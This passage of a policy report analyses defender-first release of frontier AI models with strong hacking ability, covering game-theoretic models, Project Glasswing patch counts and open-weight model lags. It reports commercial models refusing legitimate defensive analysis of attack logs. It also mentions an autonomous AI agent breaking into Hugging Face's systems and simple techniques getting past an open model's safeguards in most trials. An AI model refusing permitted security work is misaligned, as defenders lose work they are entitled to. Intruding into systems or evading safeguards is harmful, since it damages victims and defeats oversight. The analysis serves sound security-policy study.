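defender = 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 ≈ 10.2 rounds

The final 1 is the round the defender needs to ship the patch. On average, the attacker has a working exploit three weeks before the patch exists.

Suppose instead that the attacker has only Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's earlier model. The chance of finding the flaw falls to 22% per round and the chance of writing the exploit to 14%:

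attacker = 1/0.22 + 1/0.14 ≈ 11.7 rounds

The defender, who still has Mythos Preview, now finishes first. The developer's options compare as follows.

| Release policy | Attacker's model | Defender's model | Rounds to exploit | Rounds to shipped patch | First on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 | Attacker, by 3.1 |
| Total embargo | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 | Attacker, by 1.5 |
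| Defender-first window | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | 11.7 | 10.2 | Defender, by 1.5 |

A public release speeds up both attackers and defenders, while a total embargo, under which not even defenders get the model, speeds up neither. In both cases the two sides have the same model, and attackers finish first because they have fewer steps to complete. Only early access for defenders gives them a model that attackers lack. A total embargo still looks better than a public release, because Mythos Preview improved exploit writing more than it improved patching. A developer that couldn't arrange early access for defenders would therefore still have some reason to wait.

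Under the defender-first window, the defender finishes the patch 1.5 rounds before the attacker has a working exploit, but only about 17% of machines have the patch by then. A rough estimate of the damage treats the average times as certain and ignores exploits derived from the patch. Under public release, the attacker does full damage for 3.1 rounds before the patch ships. Damage per round then falls steadily to zero over the next nine rounds, adding 4.5 units for a total of about 7.6. The total is 6.0 for the embargo and 3.1 for the defender-first window. Real attackers sometimes finish sooner than average, and even with Opus 4.6, an attacker has about a 3% chance of a working exploit after only two rounds.

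Landolt and colleagues attribute the attacker's lead to the defender's extra steps, but their estimates suggest that this is only part of the reason. With GPT-4o, the oldest model they considered, the same calculation shows the attacker needing 39.3 rounds and the defender 34.7, so the defender would usually ship a patch first despite the extra steps. The attacker moves ahead with Claude Opus 4.5 and extends its lead with each later model. Between GPT-4o and Mythos Preview, the chance of writing an exploit in a given round rose more than sixfold, while the chance of testing a patch successfully only tripled. A future model that improved patching more than exploitation could narrow the attacker's lead, even if the developer released it to everyone at once.

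### How long a window, and how many fewer attacks

The full game includes luck and lets both sides choose which flaw to work on. When Landolt and colleagues gave both sides each successive model at the same time, from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the attack frequency (roughly, the share of rounds in which the attacker uses an exploit) rose from 0.27 to 0.34. The defender's welfare barely changed, from −13.79 to −13.22. Attacks became more frequent, but the average attack did less damage because defenders patched sooner. Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

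With two flaws, the developer's best choice for Mythos Preview is a defender-first window of 24 rounds, or 168 days. Compared with immediate public release, this lowers the attack frequency by about a fifth, from 0.34 to 0.27, and raises the defender's welfare by 3.48. The researchers assume that each round of delay lowers the developer's payoff by 0.05, or 1.2 over the whole window, which leaves a net gain of about 2.3. If the attacker stayed on Opus 4.6 while the defender had Mythos Preview, the welfare gain would be 3.75, so a longer window would add little.

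The researchers tested how much the result for a single flaw depended on their estimates of the success rates. They drew 150 sets of rates at random from the range of the estimates and solved the game again for each. Early access for defenders was the best policy in 95% of the draws and reduced the attack frequency by 23% on average. The median window was 12 rounds (84 days), and the window was between 9 and 15 rounds in four-fifths of the draws.

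The 24-round and 12-round windows come from the same game with the same penalty for delay. They differ in length because the number of flaws differs. The defender can take only one step per round, so with two flaws it must split its time between two patches.

The researchers ran the same test on earlier pairs of models. For the modest step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, early access was best in 80% of draws and reduced the attack frequency by only 14%. For the proportionally larger step from GPT-4o to OpenAI's o4-mini, it reduced the frequency by 41%. Early access therefore helps most when a new model is far ahead of the one attackers already have, and developers have less reason to run such a programme for every minor upgrade.

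Defenders benefit most if the new model helps them with the slow parts of their work. When the researchers varied the success rates, those for testing and writing patches most affected attacks and the defender's welfare. A programme that only produces lists of flaws would miss much of the benefit. Faster installation also helps, because the attacker stops relying on exploits derived from patches once about 45% of machines install the patch each round, a rate that achieves full coverage in about 16 days instead of 63.

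### Estimates from a panel of language models

Nobody has measured how often an attacker with Opus 4.6 succeeds in writing an exploit in a given week. Landolt and colleagues estimated such success rates by having GPT-5.1 play five security specialists, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. They gave each role the same benchmark results and technical documents, then averaged the five estimates. Benchmarks usually record whether a model completes a whole task under test conditions, so the estimates are guesses about what those scores imply for one step of a real attack over seven days.

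The 95% figure is how often early access is the better option when the rates vary by as much as the five simulated experts disagreed. All five were the same language model reading the same evidence, so they could share an error that wouldn't show up in their disagreement or in the 95% figure.

The change in who finishes first is especially sensitive to the estimates. If an attacker with Opus 4.6 had an 18% chance per round of writing the exploit, instead of 14%, the exploit and the patch would arrive at about the same time, and 18% is within the panel's margin of disagreement. Early access would still help, because the attacker would need about ten rounds instead of seven. It is therefore much safer to claim that a defender-first window slows attackers relative to defenders than to claim that defenders finish first.

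The researchers also had to choose the cost of delay. They had no public data on it, so they tried a range of values and picked one from the part of the range where an intermediate window comes out best. This single number covers both the developer's lost sales and everything the public loses by waiting. It is also the only reason to end the window, because holding the attacker back never hurts the defender in this game. At about 0.145 per round, three times the chosen value, a 24-round window would be no better than immediate release. Landolt and colleagues accept that the calibration doesn't give a precise duration, and 168 days is best read as "months rather than weeks".

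### Attackers, defenders and flaws outside the game

In the game, the attacker has no other source of the new capability, so it stays one generation behind until the developer opens access. But *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) warns that even restricted models can leak or be replicated. If open-weight models lag by as much as Commey estimates, a substitute could also arrive before a 168-day window closes.

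In the game, attackers also get the new model's full hacking ability on the day of public release. Model safeguards could block much of that ability and let a developer open general access sooner, but Landolt and colleagues leave them to future work.

The game is limited to three flaws to keep the computation manageable, but real defenders face many more. Silvanovich reports that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year. A large vendor can work on many patches at once, which the game doesn't allow, so the window doesn't have to double when the number of flaws does. A volunteer who maintains a small open-source project is more like the defender in the game. Anthropic tries to send such maintainers reports no faster than they can handle them, and includes a suggested patch where it can. If reports arrive faster than maintainers can write and test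 fixes, part of the head start is wasted.

There is also only one defender, who has early access and is responsible for all the software at risk. An actual programme may leave out some vendors. For their customers, the early-access period is more like an embargo followed by a public release, unless members of the programme also search those vendors' software and report what they find.

Finally, the game assumes that the defender always works as fast as it can. Real vendors don't, which is why Arora, Telang and Xu recommended deadlines. A vendor that knows attackers won't have the new model for 168 days may put off its patches, much as vendors did before Project Zero set deadlines. A developer can guard against this by keeping the model from the public for several months and, during that time, giving vendors 30 or 45 days to fix each flaw the model finds.

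## What defenders achieved with early access to Claude Mythos Preview

The main real-world trial of a defender-first window began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that it would give Mythos Preview to selected defenders but not to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists twelve launch partners, including Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, so they could search their own software and open-source projects for flaws. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks before the announcement.

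Anthropic made a wider release conditional on better model safeguards, which it planned to try on a less capable model first. It set no target for how much software defenders should patch before that release, and many of the flaws it had reported were still unpatched when it released Fable to the public.

### How dangerous the model was

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder reports that a later version, the one partners received, finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed the institute's other simulated attack.

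The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off security alerts carried no penalty for the model. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

The largest advance was in writing exploits. Willison quotes an Anthropic test on flaws already patched in Firefox. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. The research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into one index. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on that index, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

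Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at *finding* flaws, because Project Glasswing also greatly increased spending on the search. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. This weakens the claim that defenders needed this particular model, although its ability to write exploits also helped them. A working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real, which saves people from checking false alarms.

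### From 38,000 candidates to 629 patches

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws that Mythos Preview and its other models have found in open-source software. It leaves out whatever partners find in their own products. On 2 November 2026 it gave these counts:

| Stage | Number | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|
| Found | 37,966 | Every candidate flaw, most of which no outside firm has reviewed |
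| Confirmed | 6,009 | Candidates that outside security firms judged real, out of 6,376 reviewed |
| Reported | 5,087 | Findings sent to the maintainers of 680 projects, 3,225 of them without outside review |
| Patched | 629 | Reported flaws for which maintainers have released a fix |

The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed, but they reviewed only about 17% of the total, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out. A "confirmed" flaw may also be one that someone else had already reported, or one the maintainer doesn't intend to fix.

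In open-source software, the bottleneck was reviewing and reporting flaws, not finding them. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step" for reporting, and only 1,862 findings had reached maintainers through that review. Many confirmed flaws were still unreported because Anthropic and the security firms lacked the capacity.

Patching was slow as well. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, listed 1,596 flaws as reported and 97 as patched on 22 May. By November the patched share had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch had grown from about 1,500 to about 4,500. Some of those flaws had been reported only days earlier.

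VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes rather than 629, and Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) repeats the lower figure. KIberblick traced the difference to Anthropic's ledger of individual findings, which marks 217 entries as "fixed". The 629 also include flaws that maintainers fixed without answering the report. The higher figure is the better measure of patching, but it still supports VulnCheck's main complaint that discovery has far outpaced repair.

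VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, also noticed that entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 in early September to 1,670 in early November. It attributes the rise to reporting delays, because the longer a finding goes unreported, the more likely someone else is to find the same flaw. Such a sudden jump could partly reflect a change in how Anthropic labels entries. But if VulnCheck is right, the delays also give attackers time to find these flaws.

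### Firefox and curl

Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, shows what a well-staffed team could do with early access. According to the Mozilla post quoted by Schneier (2026) in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had identified, while a search with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. The comparison isn't controlled, because Mozilla's staff had been working "around the clock" on security flaws since February. Mozilla also said that an elite human researcher could have found any of the flaws (The Next Web, *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*), so the model's advantage was that it found so many so quickly.

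The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, gained much less for their time. Their code is among the most heavily audited in the world. In May, lead maintainer Daniel Stenberg said that hours of checking had reduced five "confirmed" findings from Mythos Preview to one low-severity flaw. He saw no evidence that the model did better than the AI tools curl had already used. According to VulnCheck, curl later decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic did not describe vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine.

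Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public posts, because of an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. Attackers can now read about these flaws as soon as the maintainers do, so the project has lost part of the protection that private disclosure gives.

Stenberg was already spending hours a day on AI-generated reports, many of them good, when Project Glasswing began. The programme added to the volume of reports, and Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) acknowledges that some maintainers asked the company to slow down. In October, Anthropic launched a free scanner for open-source projects, which maintainers have to sign up for. It sends reports with proposed fixes, according to Gooding's *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (2026). VulnCheck objects that the scanner shifts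 the work of checking onto maintainers.

In its May update, Anthropic said serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. By then, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. If the average covers only finished patches, it is a poor guide to the flaws that take longest to fix.

### Large vendors and the attacks on them

Anthropic's counts can't show what would have happened without early access. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares the flaws published by 13 firms with access (the launch partners and IBM, which joined in May) with those published by 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's rules exclude. The data cover the six months before and after the launch.

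Relative to the Chinese firms, firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they published, an increase of about 36 per firm per month. High-impact flaws rose about two and a half times. The result depends heavily on the comparison group. Relative to 26 large firms from other countries, the increase was about 40%, with weaker statistical support. That comparison runs only until May because some of those firms may have got access in June.

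Only part of the increase came from Mythos Preview. The firms' own teams went from about 4 credited finds per firm per month to 32, but this accounts for only about a third of the rise. Reports from outside researchers, who did not have the model, roughly tripled. Public AI tools may have helped these researchers, and some internal finds probably went uncredited, so the share due to early access is uncertain.

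Mosk found no sign that the large vendors became slower at fixing flaws, and could rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. He used reports from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes outsiders' discoveries to vendors and records the dates. These data cover only flaws that the vendors fixed and disclosed. Anthropic said that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month or so, whereas Mosk's 13 firms published only about 470 extra flaws a month. The two figures cover different groups of companies, but the gap suggests that large vendors also had a backlog of unfixed flaws. Nobody knows how many users installed the patches for the flaws that were fixed.

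The number of attacks did not clearly change. Both before and after the launch, attackers exploited about 6.5 of the flaws that the 13 firms published each month, counting attacks up to three months after publication. The share of flaws exploited fell by roughly two-thirds in some comparisons, but that was because the firms published many more flaws that attackers weren't using. Mosk's data rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall, so they neither confirm nor contradict the game model of Landolt and colleagues, in which a 168-day window made attacks about a fifth less frequent.

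A benefit might also appear later, because attackers had probably developed most of the zero-day exploits they used between April and September before the programme began. If a defender fixes a flaw that someone would have exploited next year, the prevented attack won't appear in any database. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only 2 of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and treats this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but the number would also be low if the programme had fixed dangerous flaws in time.

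All of this assumes, as Mosk does, that attackers did not have the model. But Mosk also mentions a "leak of the model" in March without saying what leaked or who obtained it. An attacker with a stolen copy would have good reason to hide it, so a lack of known misuse would be weak evidence that none occurred.

### Who was left out, and how access widened

All the launch partners are headquartered in the United States. Independent researchers and firms based in China or Russia could not join. The first group included few organisations from power, water or healthcare, where patching tends to be slowest.

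Some of the benefit reached other firms indirectly, because outside researchers turned to those firms' code when the large firms began searching their own. Mosk estimates that an outside researcher who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other vendors outside China. Part of this shift may continue an earlier trend.

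On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare. The company thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the most advanced tools. The US government's ban interrupted the programme later that month. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that a set of US organisations regained access to the successor model, Mythos 5, once the government approved it. Defenders can therefore lose early access if a government treats their access as part of the danger.

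In August, Anthropic added Claude Mythos 5 to Claude Security, its code-scanning product (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Customers see what the model finds but can't give it instructions directly, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). This lets many more defenders benefit without giving each of them a tool for attack. In October, Anthropic opened three tiers of access to security professionals who qualify, and moved the Glasswing members into one of them.

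OpenAI chose a different form of trusted access, withholding a capability, whereas Anthropic at first withheld a whole model. On 30 April its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that GPT-5.5-Cyber would go to selected defenders, according to Doolpa's *Anthropic Launches Claude Security in Public Beta* (2026). The public could use the ordinary GPT-5.5, which restricted high-risk hacking requests. This approach withholds much less from the public, but it relies on the public version's restrictions working from the first day. OpenAI also had less capability to withhold. On ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 and Mythos Preview 57.2.

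### Whether the restriction was marketing

A company attracts attention by calling its product too dangerous to sell, and in June the security writer Bruce Schneier described Project Glasswing as "a fantastic PR move." In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. VulnCheck raised a similar suspicion about the lack of evidence at launch.

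Willison granted that such a claim is "a great way to build buzz" but thought the caution was justified, because respected maintainers had independently noticed how good AI-generated reports had become. Anthropic has since answered part of the complaint about secrecy. Its ledger contains a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, for each finding it has reported or plans to report, so outsiders can later check the published details against the hash. But nobody outside the programme can check the 10,000 serious flaws that Anthropic says its partners found.

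Schneier's doubt about finding flaws is reasonable, given curl's experience and Epoch AI's point about spending. The case for withholding the model rests more on its ability to exploit flaws, and the UK government's tests support Anthropic on that point. The danger could justify the restriction even if the restriction is also good publicity. Anthropic's commercial interest is a stronger reason to doubt its account of how much the programme achieved, especially where the company is the only source for the numbers.

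## Whether less careful actors get the capability anyway

A developer that withholds a model can be sure of denying it only to its own customers, such as hospitals and small software firms. An intelligence agency may still be able to steal the weights, and a criminal group may be able to download a comparable model from a company with looser rules. According to this objection, the careful developer loses sales and the public loses the benefits, while the least careful developer determines how fast the capability spreads. The delay could even make the public less safe, because attackers with money and skill may find a substitute sooner than the small organisations they attack.

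If the objection is right, withholding the model doesn't make most attackers wait longer for the capability, so the third premise of the argument for delay is false. Whether the objection is right depends on how soon each kind of attacker can get a substitute and how good the substitute is.

### OpenAI catches up in three weeks

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it expected another company to need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking skills, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 23 days later, on 30 April. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4% on the institute's expert-level tasks, which include reverse engineering and writing exploits, compared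 with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. The companies' earlier models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 52.4% and 48.6%.

GPT-5.5 also finished the institute's 32-step simulated network attack in 2 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be chance with so few attempts. The two models performed about equally on these tests, but Mythos Preview was clearly ahead on ExploitBench, the test of exploit writing.

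Anthropic's estimate was therefore much too long. But the result didn't mean attackers had the capability, because they still had to defeat OpenAI's safeguards or pass its vetting. A rival's release makes a delay pointless only against attackers who can use the rival's model in an attack.

### Routes to a substitute

Other companies may develop the capability without trying to. The Decoder reports that AISI increasingly sees hacking skill as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. For example, according to a wire story by Baptista and Chen, the Chinese company Z.ai built its open-weight model GLM-5.3 on the same base as GLM-5.2 but trained it for longer and in more varied task environments. Z.ai said the model acquired its cybersecurity skills through this training. Any company that trains a model to program better will probably also make it better at hacking, and one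 developer's delay does nothing to slow this.

A thief who steals the weights gets the withheld model itself, and delaying public release doesn't close this route either.

Distillation is training one model on another's outputs. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling from Anthropic's models. It also suggests that distillation may explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 is so far behind US models at writing exploits. One plausible reason is that a public model with good safeguards refuses to write exploits, so its answers contain few examples to copy. If so, withholding a dangerous capability slows its spread through distillation, because other developers can't get the outputs they would need for training.

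Attackers can also buy access through a middleman who holds a valid account. The developer then sees the middleman's name but not the user's. A trusted-access programme limited to a few hundred vetted organisations makes such resale harder than it is when anyone can sign up, but doesn't rule it out.

### Better tools around weaker models

Attackers may be able to get a dangerous capability without a better model. A model that searches for software flaws usually works inside a scaffold, or harness, which is a program that gives it tools, divides up the task and checks its results. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) argue that offensive capability is a property of the model, the harness and the test procedure combined, so restricting the model is necessary but not sufficient.

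Researchers planted nine flaws in software and tested a model with only 1.2 billion parameters, small enough for consumer hardware, on it. The full system, which also included pattern-matching rules, a collection of exploits written by people, and a tool that detects memory errors while a program runs, found all nine. Without the hand-made components, the model could not demonstrate any of the flaws by crashing the program, though it identified the right line of code for two.

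This supports the objection less than it first appears to. Most of the skill evidently came from the hand-made parts, so an attacker would still need an expert to write them. Flaws planted by researchers may also be easier to find than those in real software.

AgentFlow, a project that Riegler and colleagues describe, is better evidence. It optimises the harness automatically. The same model scored between 20% and 80% on a benchmark of 89 tasks, depending on the harness. With an open-weight model, AgentFlow found ten previously unknown flaws in a widely used web browser. The browser's maker confirmed all ten, including two critical ones that let an attacker break out of the browser's protective isolation. But the search used 192 graphics processors for a week, which a state or a rich criminal group could afford but most casual attackers could not.

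Companies have started to market the same approach. Baptista and Chen report that in June the Chinese security firm 360 said it had matched Mythos at finding flaws by combining AI models with security data and automated tools.

Better tools also help stronger models, so they don't necessarily close the gap. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the best closed models' remaining advantage less to security knowledge than to their ability to keep a long operation going after setbacks. A good harness can supply some of that persistence. A delay that targets only model capability may therefore end early if someone improves the tools, which is one of the ways Toner feared the adaptation buffer could run out.

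### How far behind open-weight models are

A company that publishes weights makes its model available to everyone, including people no hosted service would knowingly accept. Evaluators measure how far an open-weight model lags by finding when a closed model first reached the same score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest overall figure, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry at Epoch AI, gives the newest for hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and two evaluations by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) came out earlier in 2026.

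| Measured by | Date | Open-weight model | Skill | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | About 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Overall | About 3 months |

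AISI's lower figure comes from 70 short tasks. Its upper figure comes from simulated network attacks, which AISI treats as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. In AISI's internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months. The hacking lag has probably shrunk since then, but Barry's figure doesn't suggest that it kept shrinking after July.

The estimated lag depends heavily on which tests are used. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek selected, V4 Pro looked about as capable as closed models released two months earlier. CAISI fixed its own set of tests in advance, included some that are not public, and put the model eight months behind. A lag calculated from public benchmarks may therefore be too short. Raschka's comparison also covers only publicly available models, and companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. The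 best US open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind on his measure, so much of the pressure on American developers comes from China.

An average can also hide large differences between skills. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Chrome (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*). Kimi K3 never produced an exploit that let it run arbitrary code on the target, whereas the most capable models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. But in one of ten attempts, it completed the 32-step network attack that no model had finished before Mythos Preview. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, less than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

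GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, came closer still. Z.ai reported a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, near the 57.2% reported for Mythos Preview but far below the 78.0% for its successor, Mythos 5. In late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived." In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

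Anthropic has a commercial reason to call a free competitor dangerous, but Epoch AI's researchers found much the same. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users. For about $1,000 of computing, the model identified the flaws and built an attack that could read files and steal passwords from anyone who loaded a web page. The attack worked against six recent versions of Firefox.

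The protection Anthropic gained by withholding Mythos Preview from attackers lasted roughly four to five months for exploit writing. The 168-day window that Landolt and colleagues calculated would have ended on 22 September, several weeks after GLM-5.3 appeared.

These lags don't directly measure how long attackers wait. Some attackers will get a substitute through theft or a middleman before anyone publishes one. Others won't have the hardware to run a model they can download. Moonshot, for example, recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3. Cost is less of an obstacle for smaller models. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek V4 Pro was also by far the least capable of the three.

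### Whom withholding delays

Commey's model is based on how attackers and defenders differ when a developer withholds an AI system. Sophisticated attackers can pursue a substitute. Defenders can too, but many are small organisations with fewer ways to get one. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to obtain.

In the model, each group finds an adequate substitute at a random time, with rate *λ* and an average wait of 1/*λ* years. Commey's starting values for *λ* are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers (an average wait of about 1.05 years) and 0.70 for defenders (about 1.43 years). These are illustrative assumptions, not measurements.

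If a group has several independent routes to a capability, their rates add. Suppose an attacker could expect an open-weight substitute after one year on average, a distilled one after two and a stolen model after four. The rates are 1, 0.5 and 0.25 per year, which total 1.75, so the average wait for the first to arrive is a little under seven months. Perfect security against theft would extend this only to eight months, because the two faster routes would still be open.

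Commey then adds up the time each group spends with the capability, counting later years for less. With a discount rate *ρ*, the expected total is:

time with the capability = *λ* / (*ρ* × (*λ* + *ρ*))

At Commey's discount rate of 0.35, this gives 2.09 discounted years for sophisticated attackers and 1.90 for defenders. Immediate release would give both groups the maximum of 2.86. The result always rises with *λ*, so restriction gives attackers more discounted time with the capability than defenders exactly when attackers find substitutes faster. Commey calls this access inversion.

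Without release, the chance that a group has a substitute within one year is 1 − e^(−*λ*). Immediate release raises this chance to 100%.

| Group | Rate *λ* | Chance of a substitute within a year | Added by release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.95 | 61% | 39 points |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 50% | 50 points |
| Opportunistic attackers with no other source | 0 | 0% | 100 points |

Opportunistic attackers gain the most from release here, followed by defenders and then sophisticated attackers. The order of the last two is easily reversed. If defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 and sophisticated attackers at only 0.2, the sophisticated attackers gain 3.7 times as much as defenders. They can also gain more even when they find substitutes faster, if each of them gets much more use out of the model than a defender does.

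An incident in July 2026 shows how restrictions can hinder a defender during an attack. An autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face. The company's security team wanted to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the commercial models it tried first refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team did the analysis with GLM-5.2 running on its own machines.

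The attacker in this case was mainly an unreleased research model that OpenAI had been testing with reduced safeguards, so delaying public release couldn't have prevented the attack. Looser rules on hosted models would have helped the defenders. But this is one incident, and nobody has counted how often hosted models refuse legitimate security work.

Commey assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. That assumption fits theft and resold access better than it fits open weights. When Z.ai published GLM-5.3, attackers and defenders could download it on the same day. Such a release narrows access inversion, and the two groups then differ mainly in how quickly they can put the model to use.

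### When broad release beats control

The sooner attackers can get a capability without a release, the weaker the case for restricting it, because more of the harm would happen anyway. Commey derives the point at which broad release becomes better than controlled access. Let *H* be the harm that sophisticated attackers would do if they had the capability from the first day. Let *B* be everything else that release changes, which is the benefits to users and defenders minus the harm from opportunistic attackers and from being unable to recall the weights.

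Under restriction, a share *λ*/(*λ* + *ρ*) of *H* happens anyway, because attackers find substitutes. Release adds the rest. It is therefore better when *B* exceeds *H* × *ρ*/(*λ* + *ρ*), which means that the attackers' rate must be above:

*λ*\* = *ρ* × (*H* − *B*) / *B*

If *B* is a quarter of *H*, the threshold is 1.05, and release is better than control if attackers would find a substitute within about 11 months on average. At Commey's starting value of 0.95, control is slightly better. If *B* is only a tenth of *H*, release is better only if attackers would find a substitute within about four months.

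The formula works only when *B* is positive and smaller than *H*. If opportunistic misuse and the downside of an irreversible release outweigh all the benefits, *B* is negative. Control is then better however quickly sophisticated attackers find substitutes, so the fact that they will get the capability anyway is not a reason to release it. A capability that lets amateurs cause mass deaths would be an example. If *B* is larger than *H*, release is better even when attackers have no substitute.

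### Whether defenders finish in time

For a defender-first window, the developer needs to know whether defenders will have protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the window closes. Commey gives defenders a deployment rate *μ*, so that they take 1/*μ* years on average. For a window of *τ* years, the chance of success is:

*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

The fraction is the chance that defenders beat the attackers if the window never closes. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

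At Commey's starting values, *μ* is 2.5 and *λ* is 0.95, so defenders need about five months and attackers about a year. For a one-year window:

2.5/3.45 × (1 − e^(−3.45)) ≈ 0.72 × 0.97 ≈ 0.70

Now suppose defenders need two years on average (*μ* = 0.5) and attackers need three months (*λ* = 4):

0.5/4.5 × (1 − e^(−4.5)) ≈ 0.11 × 0.99 ≈ 0.11

A longer window would not help much in either case, and defenders gain far more by working faster. Even an unlimited window would raise the chances only to 0.72 and 0.11, because one side has almost certainly finished by the end of the year.

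Given the measured lags, the chance is probably below 0.70. If attackers find a substitute after five months on average, and defenders are as fast as Commey assumes, the chance for a one-year window is about 0.51. Many defenders are slower than that, judging by the low share of patched flaws in open-source software under Project Glasswing.

The formula treats protection as a single event that either happens in time or doesn't. Real defenders finish at different times, so 0.51 is better read as a rough share of defenders who would be ready. The formula also assumes that, if no substitute has appeared yet, one is as likely to appear in the first week as in the thirtieth. Training a comparable model takes months, so early substitutes are probably rarer than the formula assumes, which favours short windows.

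### How much the best policy depends on the assumptions

Commey also compares four policies: controlled access, a defender-first window followed by public release, open weights with default safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. At the starting values, a defender-first window of 1.72 years performs best, narrowly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. Commey warns against treating that length as a recommendation, because it is close to the two-year maximum the calculation allows.

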